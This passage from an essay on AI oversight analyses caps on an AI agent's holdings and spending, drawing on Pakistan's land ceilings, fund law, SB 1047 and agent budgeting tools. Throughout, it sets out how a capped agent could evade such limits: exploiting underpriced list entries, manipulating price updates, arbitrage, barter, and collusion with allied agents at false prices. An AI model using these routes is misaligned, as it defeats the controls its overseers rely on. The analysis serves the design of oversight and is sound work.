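The agent can reach this bound by holding only the resource with the largest ratio. Suppose the list has a GPU-hour at $2 and a megawatt-hour at $50, and the market has since moved to $3 and $40. Under a $6,000 cap, the agent could hold any of these:

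| Holdings | List value | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 GPU-hours | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| $6,000 in cash | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 120 megawatt-hours | $6,000 | $4,800 |

The agent can also gain room under the cap by trading, as it can with any weights that differ from market prices. Swapping the 120 megawatt-hours for 1,600 GPU-hours would lower the list value of its holdings to $3,200. The agent can benefit from price changes it didn't cause, as long as it notices which listed prices are too low or predicts which ones soon will be.

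The bound depends on the most underpriced entry in the list, not the average one. If 999 list prices stay accurate but the market price of the thousandth resource rises tenfold, the agent can hold $60,000 worth of that resource under a $6,000 cap, provided enough of it exists. If any resource has a list price of zero, there is no bound.

### Pakistan's land ceilings

In 1959, 1972 and 1977, Pakistan used a rule of this kind to limit how much farmland one person could own. The limits were set partly in "produce index units". *Pakistan: Land Reforms Reconsidered* (Hussain 2015, first published in 1989) describes a unit as a measure of the gross value of output per acre for each type of soil. The ratings came from revenue settlements, which were official land assessments for taxation, made before the partition of India in 1947. The 1972 law still relied on settlements from the 1940s.

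Each law set a limit in acres and another in units, and an owner could use whichever allowed more land:

| Law | Irrigated acres | Unirrigated acres | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 500 | 1,000 | 36,000 |
| 1972, first version | 150 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1972, as amended | 150 | 300 | 12,000 |
| 1977 | 100 | 200 | 8,000 |

The first version of the 1972 law, the Chief Martial Law Administrator's *Land Reforms Regulation, 1972* (1972), raised the limit to 18,000 units for an owner who had a working tractor or a powerful enough tubewell (a pumped well). The amendment lowered this to 14,000. Dawn's *Land reforms announced* (2022), a reprint of a 1972 newspaper article, reports that the president told the nation the ceiling was falling by 70%. The ceiling did fall by 70% in irrigated acres, but by only 58% in units.

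Hussain cites estimates by the economist Mahmood Hasan Khan, from a book of 1981, of what the amended law allowed in practice. An owner with a tractor or tubewell could keep 466 acres in Punjab and 560 in Sindh, instead of 150. Dividing 14,000 units by these areas gives ratings of about 30 units an acre in Punjab and 25 in Sindh. From those ratings one can work out how much each provision added:

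| Irrigated acres one owner could keep | Punjab | Sindh |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in acres | 150 | 150 |
| Limit of 12,000 units | 400 | 480 |
| With 2,000 more for a tractor or tubewell | 466 | 560 |
| With transfers within the family | 932 | 1,120 |

The problem in the last row would have arisen even with perfectly accurate ratings, because the ceilings applied to individuals and an owner could put land in the names of relatives while keeping control of it. The 1972 law cancelled transfers that owners above the limit had made since 20 December 1971, and allowed officials to cancel doubtful earlier ones going back to March 1967. The Punjab Assembly's *Land Reforms (Punjab Amendment) Act, 1973* then exempted transfers to heirs from the rule on earlier transfers. Khan's chapter *Agriculture* (2021), which has figures up to 1988, attributes the decline of very large holdings since the late 1960s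 to transfers within families, which owners made both before and after the reforms.

The gap between 150 acres and 400 or 480 comes from the units, and Hussain attributes it to outdated ratings. Yields had improved since the 1940s, and farmers had changed their crops and planted more often. According to Khan's chapter, farm output grew by just over 5% a year in the 1960s, or more than 60% over the decade. But part of the gap may have existed from the start, because a limit of 12,000 units matches 150 acres only if an acre rates 80 units. Working out how much of the difference between 80 and 30 units was due to the age of the ratings would have required rating the same land again in 1972. The ownership data were also poor, since neither the 1960 nor the 1972 census revealed who actually owned the land, as Perry notes in a review of Khan's *Underdevelopment and Agrarian Structure in Pakistan*.

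The laws had other features that matter for a cap on an AI agent. Owners above the limit chose which land to keep, so they could keep whatever the units undervalued most, which is how a holder reaches the bound rB. Pakistan's *Land Reforms Act, 1977* also let them swap land with relatives if an official agreed and both pieces had the same value in units. An owner could therefore trade land that the units overvalued for land that they undervalued, without changing the measured total.

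The 1977 law did not count improvements an owner made after it took effect. This protected the incentive to invest, but it also let an owner at the limit keep putting money into wells and better soil. An agent might similarly hold a fixed number of listed machines and spend its income on upgrading them.

The tractor rule let owners raise their own limit, B, even though the ratings stayed fixed. At first, only people who already had a tractor or tubewell in December 1971 qualified for the allowance. The Punjab Assembly's amendment extended it to anyone who bought one later. On land rated at 30 units an acre, a new tubewell then entitled its owner to about 67 more acres.

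The 1972 law paid nothing for the land the government took, but the 1977 law paid 30 rupees a unit. After 1977, an owner above the limit therefore wanted low ratings for the land he kept and high ratings for the land he gave up.

The government acquired little land under the ceilings. According to Hussain, it took over 1.9 million acres under the 1959 law, 57% of it uncultivated, and about 0.6 million under the 1972 law. Owners who declared more land than they could keep in 1959 still had an average of 4,033 acres each afterwards, eight times the limit for irrigated land. That average reflects every gap in the law, including an extra allowance for orchards, so it does not measure the error in the ratings.

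### Updating the list

A price index can correct a list for a general rise in prices. The Laspeyres index, named after a nineteenth-century German economist, compares what a fixed basket of goods q costs now with what it cost on the starting date:

L = (p·q)/(p⁰·q)

A basket of 1,000 GPU-hours and 40 megawatt-hours cost $4,000 at list prices and costs $4,600 at the new prices of $3 and $40, so L is 1.15. To keep the cap near $6,000 in current money, an overseer can divide it by 1.15, which gives $5,217 at list prices. The agent can then hold computing worth $7,826 at the new prices instead of $9,000, or electricity worth $4,174 instead of $4,800.

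Computing still gets the agent almost twice as much as electricity. The index corrects the average error but not the error in relative prices, which the agent exploits by trading. Pakistan's later laws made a similar correction when they lowered the number of units but kept the old ratings. That could have worked if every acre had been underrated by the same factor, but new canals had improved some districts and not others.

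To correct relative prices, the overseer has to replace the old entries with current prices, which the agent may have influenced. In the two-good economy, the price of good 1 is 100/(ω + 10) units of good 2 when the agent has made ω units of good 1. The list starts with good 1 at 10, its price without the agent. At each update, the overseer copies the market price into the list, and the agent then makes as much as the new list allows.

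| Updates so far | List price, cap of 50 | Units allowed | List price, cap of 100 | Units allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 7.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 5.71 | 8.75 | 3.33 | 30 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 9.38 | 2.50 | 40 |
| After many | 5 | 10 | Near 0 | No limit |

With a cap of 50, updates to the price list gradually take the agent to 10 units, the amount a cap at current market prices would allow. With a cap of 100, a list that never changes would hold the agent at 10 units, but each update lets it make another 10, indefinitely. The agent can therefore add 10 units a year if the overseer updates the list annually, or 3,650 a year if the overseer updates it daily.

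Rare updates therefore slow the agent down, but they let errors from other causes accumulate, as in Pakistan. They also give the agent more to gain from manipulating each update. In the earlier pool example with no other traders, a yearly update would let the agent spend about $3,000 to get $2,750,000 of extra room under the cap for a year. This makes it even more important to average prices over the whole interval between updates.

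The basket of an index ages as well. A chained index deals with this by multiplying together a series of yearly indices, each with the previous year's basket. But it can drift when prices fall and recover. Suppose that goods A and B both cost $1 and people buy 10 of each. The next year A costs $0.50, and people buy 30 of A and 5 of B. In the third year A costs $1 again. The two yearly indices are

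(10 × 0.50 + 10 × 1)/20 = 0.75

(30 × 1 + 5 × 1)/(30 × 0.50 + 5 × 1) = 1.75

The chained index ends at about 1.31, although every price is back where it started. The Laspeyres index with the original basket returns to exactly 1. If the overseer adjusted a cap in current money by the chained index, an agent could raise that cap about 31% by making A cheap for a year and selling a lot of it. A fixed basket is safer against this manipulation because current purchases do not affect its weights.

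New goods have no entry in the old list. An overseer can take the first market price and divide it by the index, L. A new processor that costs $34,500 when L is 1.15 would then enter the list at $30,000. However, if the agent invented the processor and is the only seller, it can choose that first price. The overseer could instead price the processor by what it does. If a chip is listed at $30,000 and the new one does the same work three times as fast, the new one would count as $90,000. Someone would then have to decide which abilities matter, and some resources have no older equivalent. Pakistan's law let a provincial land commission determine ratings for areas that had none.

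Until the next update, the overseer has to treat new goods like any other unpriced resource, with the same drawbacks.

### Prices without the agent

A more ambitious rule would value holdings at what the prices would have been if the agent had done nothing. In the notation for agent-independence, these reference prices are p(∅, s), where ∅ is an empty record of actions and s is the circumstances beyond the agent's influence. They are agent-independent by definition and, unlike a fixed list, change with outside events.

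In the two-good economy, the price of good 1 without the agent is 10, so a cap of 50 allows 5 units, however many the agent could make. Suppose other people then double their stock of good 1 from 10 units to 20, for reasons unrelated to the agent. The price without the agent falls to 5, so the cap allows 10 units, while a price list fixed before the change would still allow 5.

Since the 2010s, researchers have used a comparison of this kind, called an inaction baseline, to measure the side effects of AI systems. In its two main versions, the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, or as it would become if the agent did nothing from now on. Turner's impact measure, for example, uses the second version and compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this version, researchers don't have to imagine a long history that never took place.

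The value counted under the cap depends heavily on whether the baseline assumes that the agent stops acting now or that it never acted. Suppose the agent has made 90 units of good 1 and lowered the price to 1. If it stopped now, those units would still exist and the price would stay at 1, so they would count as 90. If it had never acted, the price would be 10, so they would count as 900. A baseline that restarts at each step includes all the agent's past effects on prices, just as an updated list does, so only the baseline from the start satisfies agent-independence.

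An overseer can never observe what prices would have been without the agent. Soon after a trade, the overseer can estimate how far the trade moved the price and subtract that effect, though the result could still be wrong by a factor of two. After several years, the overseer needs a model of the whole market, including what competitors and customers would have done.

Suppose the agent's cheap production led other makers of good 1 to close. Competitors now have 10 units, but without the agent they might have had 30. The counterfactual price is then 100/30, or 3.33, and a cap of 50 allows 15 units instead of 5. The agent would argue for 30 units, while a cautious overseer would assume that the competitors would never have expanded. Both would cite evidence, but neither could check what would have happened without the agent. A cap based on counterfactual prices is open to the same disputes over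 inputs as any value computed by a model, and a later sale is even less likely to settle them.

The model also becomes less accurate over time. If it makes independent errors of about 10% a year in a price, the typical error after ten years is roughly 32%. If the errors all go in the same direction, for example because the model consistently underestimates how fast competitors would have grown, the price is off by a factor of about 2.6. The overseer can't correct the model by comparing its prices with current ones, since those include the agent's influence.

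It can also be unclear what it means for the agent to do nothing. If its owner would have run another company's AI system instead, most of the same purchases and inventions would still have happened, and prices without the agent would be close to current ones. If nobody would have done the work, prices could be very different. A resource that only the agent knows how to make would have no price if the agent did nothing.

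With several agents, the rule has to say whose actions it removes. Suppose that n agents in the two-good economy each have a cap of 5, and the rule values each agent's stock at the price that would have held without that agent alone. If each agent has ω units, the price without one of them is

100/(10 + (n − 1)ω)

With 20 agents, each can hold 10 units, but with 21 there is no limit. When the rule used current market prices, the limit disappeared at 20 agents, so the correction raises that threshold by only one agent. If the rule instead uses the price without any of the capped agents, that price is 10 and each agent can hold half a unit, however many there are. But the overseer then has to estimate what the economy would be like without them, which becomes harder as they do more of the economy's work.

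### A closed currency with posted prices

An overseer could create a market where the agent cannot move prices, instead of estimating what undistorted prices would be. Agents would hold credits that they can spend only with the overseer, who posts a price for every resource and buys or sells any amount at that price. For example, a GPU-hour might cost 2 credits whether an agent buys one or a thousand. Every agent is then a price taker, so fair trades leave the total unchanged, as in the argument from fixed prices.

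The difficulty is trade with the outside. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. They think a separate currency partly insulates the sandbox, but that a completely sealed one would be useless because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

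They worry largely that a crisis among fast-trading agents could spread to the human economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. For a cap to work, the overseer also has to keep outside prices from undermining the posted ones.

Suppose the overseer sells GPU-hours for 2 credits each, the outside price is $3, and anyone can exchange a credit for a dollar or a dollar for a credit. An agent with 6,000 credits can buy 3,000 hours and sell them outside for $9,000. It can then exchange $6,000 for new credits, keep the other $3,000 outside, and start again. If the overseer buys the hours at the outside price, it loses $3,000 each round.

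The overseer could raise the posted price to $3, but if posted prices follow outside prices, the agent can influence them by trading outside. The overseer could count the agent's outside assets towards the cap, but would then have to value them, and the credits were meant to avoid that problem. Or the overseer could stop agents from exporting what they buy. A ban on reselling GPU-hours is fairly easy to enforce if the computing runs on the overseer's machines, but the agent can still use the hours to write software for outside customers, who might give it dollars, equipment or favours in return.

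Information also crosses the boundary. An agent can spend credits on computing, make a discovery with it, and use the discovery outside the credit system, and the ledger of credits will not show that use.

Agents can also trade with each other at prices other than the posted ones. One agent might sell another 100 GPU-hours for the official 200 credits plus a promise of later work. The record would show a fair trade at the posted price. Such deals are most tempting when the overseer runs out of a resource and cannot sell it at the posted price, because the agents who want it most then have to offer something besides credits.

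No overseer can close all these routes alone because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, permeability results from many people's choices. An overseer can refuse to exchange credits for dollars, but an outsider who wants an agent's services can still pay for them with something the overseer never sees.

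## Capping what the agent spends instead of what it holds

A spending cap avoids valuing the agent's holdings at all. It limits the money the agent pays out. If K₁ is the agent's outlay in the first period, K₂ its outlay in the second, and so on, the rule after n periods is

K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ ≤ B

Each purchase counts at the price the agent paid, and later changes in market prices make no difference to the total.

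### Why a payment is harder to misstate than a value

The agent's bank and the seller each have a record of a payment, and an overseer can compare the two. An independent seller also has a reason to resist a low price, because accepting $10,000 for a $30,000 processor would mean losing $20,000. Nobody loses money when an agent undervalues a processor it already owns.

When the agent buys, it raises the price of its later purchases. In the constant-product pool with 1,000 units and $1,000,000, the agent's first $1,000,000 buys 500 units, its second buys only 167, and no budget is large enough to buy the whole stock. A value cap also tightens when purchases push up the price, but it loosens again when the price falls back, whereas money the agent has spent does not return to its budget.

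The pool manoeuvre that hid $2,750,000 for about $3,000 in fees has no purpose under a spending cap, which doesn't measure what the agent still holds. Buying back the 1,000 units would also use $500,000 of the budget.

Like any valuation at cost, a spending total depends on which agent is buying, because two agents may pay different prices for the same processor. Its advantage is that the agent cannot later lower a sum it has already paid.

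### Three periods under each cap

Suppose two agents buy prepaid GPU-hours. One has a $6,000 cap on the market value of its holdings, and the other has a $6,000 cap on its total spending. Their principals supply money only when they buy, so neither agent holds cash. Each buys 1,500 hours in the first period and as many as its cap allows after that. The price doubles in the second period. By the third, the price has fallen back and each agent has used 1,000 hours.

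| Period | Price per hour | Holdings cap: hours bought | Hours then held | Spending cap: hours bought | Hours then held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | $4 | 0 | 1,500 | 750 | 2,250 |
| 3 | $2 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 0 | 1,250 |

In the second period, the price rise alone brings the value of the agent's hours up to the holdings cap. The agent with the spending cap still has $3,000 to spend, and ends the period with hours worth $9,000. In the third period it can buy nothing, although its remaining hours are worth only $2,500. The agent with the holdings cap can buy again, because it has used some hours and the rest have fallen in price. Over the three periods, the holdings cap lets an agent buy 4,000 hours for $8,000, while the spending cap lets it buy 2,250 hours for $6,000.

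A lifetime budget eventually stops an agent from buying anything, so an overseer would usually want to renew it. But renewal removes the limit on accumulation, since an agent with $6,000 a quarter can buy $240,000 of durable goods in ten years. The overseer could instead return the purchase price to the budget whenever the agent uses something up. That rule caps the agent's holdings at historical cost, which rewards the agent for keeping whatever has risen in value.

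### Budgets in current agent software

Developers can already cap what an AI agent spends, though mostly on its own use of AI models. Providers charge for this by the token, a short piece of text. The *Budget* page in the software company Docker's documentation describes optional limits on the dollars, tokens and working time a run can use. Agents that share a named budget also share its limits, because otherwise a run could multiply its allowance by creating more sub-agents. Each new session starts with a fresh budget.

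The software checks the total between turns, so a run can exceed its limit by the cost of the turn in progress. In Docker's example, an agent with a $0.0300 limit stops after spending $0.0312. The excess hardly matters for model calls, but if an agent can buy a data centre in a single turn, the software needs to check the limit before the purchase.

These budgets also depend on price lists, since the software calculates the cost of each call from its token count. If a model has no listed price, as with many that developers run on their own machines, using it adds nothing to the dollar total. The software warns the developer, who can enter a price by hand. A limit on tokens or time would still stop such a run.

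A more common control is a monthly budget for a team or an account. Microsoft argues that this cannot stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run that overspent has finished. Microsoft's own system, TokenOps, keeps a running total for each run. Before a call, it can compare the most the call might cost with what is left in the budget, and then shorten or refuse the call.

Agents working on the same run need to share one spending total. In an early version of TokenOps, two agents worked on a run with a $2 budget, but each kept its own count starting from zero, so together they could spend $4. Moving the count to a shared ledger fixed this bug. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger just after each call, which is faster, but the copy can be briefly out of date. On a stricter setting, it checks the ledger before every call.

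Microsoft reports that in 27 test runs, average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 and the number of runs that succeeded within the budget rose from 18 to 26. The test was small, and part of the increase in successes follows from how success was defined, since a run that overspent could not count as one.

### Testing a limit only at the time of purchase

Under a value cap, an agent can exceed its limit just because prices rise. The US Investment Company Act of 1940 deals with a similar problem for investment funds. To count as diversified, a fund must keep at least 75% of its assets in cash, government securities, other funds, and further securities. The fund's stake in any one issuer of those further securities may not exceed 5% of the fund's assets or 10% of the issuer's voting securities, according to the copy of the Act on CustomsMobile.

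Under Section 5(c), which OpenJurist reproduces, a fund that met these requirements when it qualified keeps its status despite a later discrepancy, unless an acquisition wholly or partly caused the discrepancy. Suppose a $100 million fund exactly meets the 75% requirement, and $5 million of one company's shares count toward it. If those shares double in price and nothing else changes, they make up 9.5% of the fund. The fund remains diversified without having to sell, but it would lose that status if it bought more of the same shares, because the purchase would increase the discrepancy.

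A value cap could work the same way, with a check after each acquisition and no forced sales. In the earlier example, where the rental price of graphics processors nearly doubled in two weeks, the agent could keep its prepaid hours but buy nothing more. Nothing would limit the wealth it gained from rising prices. The check would still use market prices at the time of each purchase, so the agent could push them down just beforehand. A spending cap is also checked at each purchase, but it doesn't require valuing what the agent already owns.

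### Dollar thresholds in AI law

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, valued computing in dollars at a fixed date. Its thresholds determined which developers had safety duties and did not limit spending. But a developer that wanted to avoid those duties would have gained from a low valuation, as a capped agent does.

AGORA's archived text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably estimate that cost from the average price of cloud computing when training began. A model made by fine-tuning (further training of an existing covered model) was covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. According to Inside Global Tech, the dollar threshold was meant to exclude small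 companies' models. A state agency could later have changed the threshold for operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

This formula values computing at market prices, regardless of what the developer paid. Suppose a training run above the 10²⁶ mark takes 60 million GPU-hours, and the average market price is $2 an hour. The run counts as $120 million even if the developer owns the processors and runs them at half that cost. A discount from a friendly supplier or a fall in prices halfway through training doesn't change the figure.

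The weak point is the developer's assessment. If the developer could reasonably defend an average of $1.60 an hour, perhaps by giving more weight to long-term contracts, the same run would count as $96 million and escape the duties. The developer could also delay the start until prices fell. And if computing became cheaper every year, larger and larger models would fall below the $100 million threshold.

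Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*. A later New York bill, published by the State Senate, copied California's pricing formula and set fines of up to 5% of the developer's reported computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A developer that reported $160 million instead of $200 million would have cut its maximum first fine from $10 million to $8 million.

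New York enacted a version with a $100 million cost test in December 2025, but removed the test before the law took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law, signed on 27 March 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places heavier duties on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. California's current law, in force since January 2026, uses the same two thresholds, as does an Illinois law described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

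All three states therefore count operations and revenue, and none now puts a market price on computing. New York made the change to bring its law closer to California's, so the change is not evidence that the price formula had failed.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer partly by whether it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a very large developer, the threshold is $10 billion. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", wording that would be useful in a spending cap because it covers purchases the agent hasn't finished paying for. If an agent takes delivery of $60,000 of chips and pays for them at $1,000 a month, after three months it has paid $3,000 but incurred the full $60,000.

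Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version of the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it among three serious federal proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which Congress has passed. Another of the three, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to a real cap because it would let a government body limit the inputs companies use to develop frontier models.

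### What a spending cap misses

If the cap counts spending minus income, an agent can keep growing by reinvesting its earnings. For example, an agent that spends $6,000 and earns $9,000 can then spend $3,000 more than it could at the start. Counting all spending and ignoring income prevents this without relying on market prices. The earnings then accumulate as cash, but a separate limit on the dollars the agent holds doesn't require market prices either.

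A company can also reinvest on the agent's behalf. If the agent pays $5,000 for shares in a company that keeps all its profits and grows by 20% a year, the shares are worth about $12,400 after five years without the agent spending any more. The overseer can add the company's spending to the agent's if the agent controls the company, but would need a price for the shares if the agent owns only a small stake.

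A cap on spending doesn't count gifts, so an agent could receive $50,000 of chips from a supporter without using any of its allowance. The overseer can forbid gifts, which avoids having to price them, or count them at their market price on the day they arrive. Legal limits on acquisitions sometimes deliberately exempt assets received without payment. For example, a provision of the Investment Company Act, reproduced by GovInfo, restricts how much of a closed-end fund's voting stock other investment companies may acquire, but exempts shares they receive as dividends.

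An agent can avoid a spending cap by bartering. Suppose it does $10,000 of programming for a chip seller and takes $10,000 of chips as payment. No money changes hands, so nothing counts toward the cap. Requiring all exchanges to be in money does not solve this, because the two could invoice each other for $100. The seller would lose $9,900 on the chips but gain $9,900 on the programming, so it would have no reason to insist on the full price. To prevent this, the rule needs a market price for what the agent receives.

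**Purchases from allies at false prices.** An ally could sell the agent ten $30,000 processors for $1 each, so the agent would use $10 of its budget to acquire $300,000 of equipment. The overseer could ban purchases from allies without having to price anything, but would have to know who the allies are. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill counts affiliates under common control, a definition that would miss a separately owned AI agent with the same goals. Counting every purchase at the average market price, as SB 1047 did for computing, works even if the overseer can't identify the allies, but the agent may be able to move that price.

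**Bargains.** In the earlier example, the agent bought a $2,000,000 data centre for $1,200,000, and a spending cap would count only the $1,200,000. The overseer could instead count the higher of the price paid and the market price, if there is a dependable market price. An agent might also spread a rumour that halves the price of a resource before buying it, so the rule would need to use an average price from before the rumour. Neither version of the rule helps when the agent knows more than the market, as it did with the research projects that a valuer couldn't tell apart, because both the price paid and the market price are then too low.

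A spending cap doesn't count the value an agent adds by making things. An agent that buys $10,000 of parts and builds machines worth $100,000 has used only $10,000 of its budget. If similar machines trade regularly, the overseer can value them at the market price and count the other $90,000 against the cap. Research is much harder to count because a finding may have no market price.

A recent case shows how far the value of an agent's output can exceed what it spends. HAWK is an experimental method for digital signatures, which verify that a message is authentic, and it was designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The researcher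 who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave it advice on managing the project.

The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cut the estimated work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. If people had been using it, the same amount would have been spent, but someone who kept the finding secret might have been able to forge signatures.

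The $100,000 leaves out the cost of training the model and the researcher's time, and spending that much doesn't always buy an equally important result. Anthropic spent a similar amount on an attack against a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. That attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still completely impractical. Microsoft says of its own budgets that a cost cap doesn't show whether the money bought a correct answer. A cap also doesn't show whether a correct answer is important.

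Anthropic was running its own model, so the $100,000 is an estimate based on the price of usage and may not have been paid to anyone else. An agent with its own processors could do the same work and record little spending beyond electricity. Pricing its computing at market rates, as SB 1047 did, would count that work, but the HAWK attack would still come to about $100,000.
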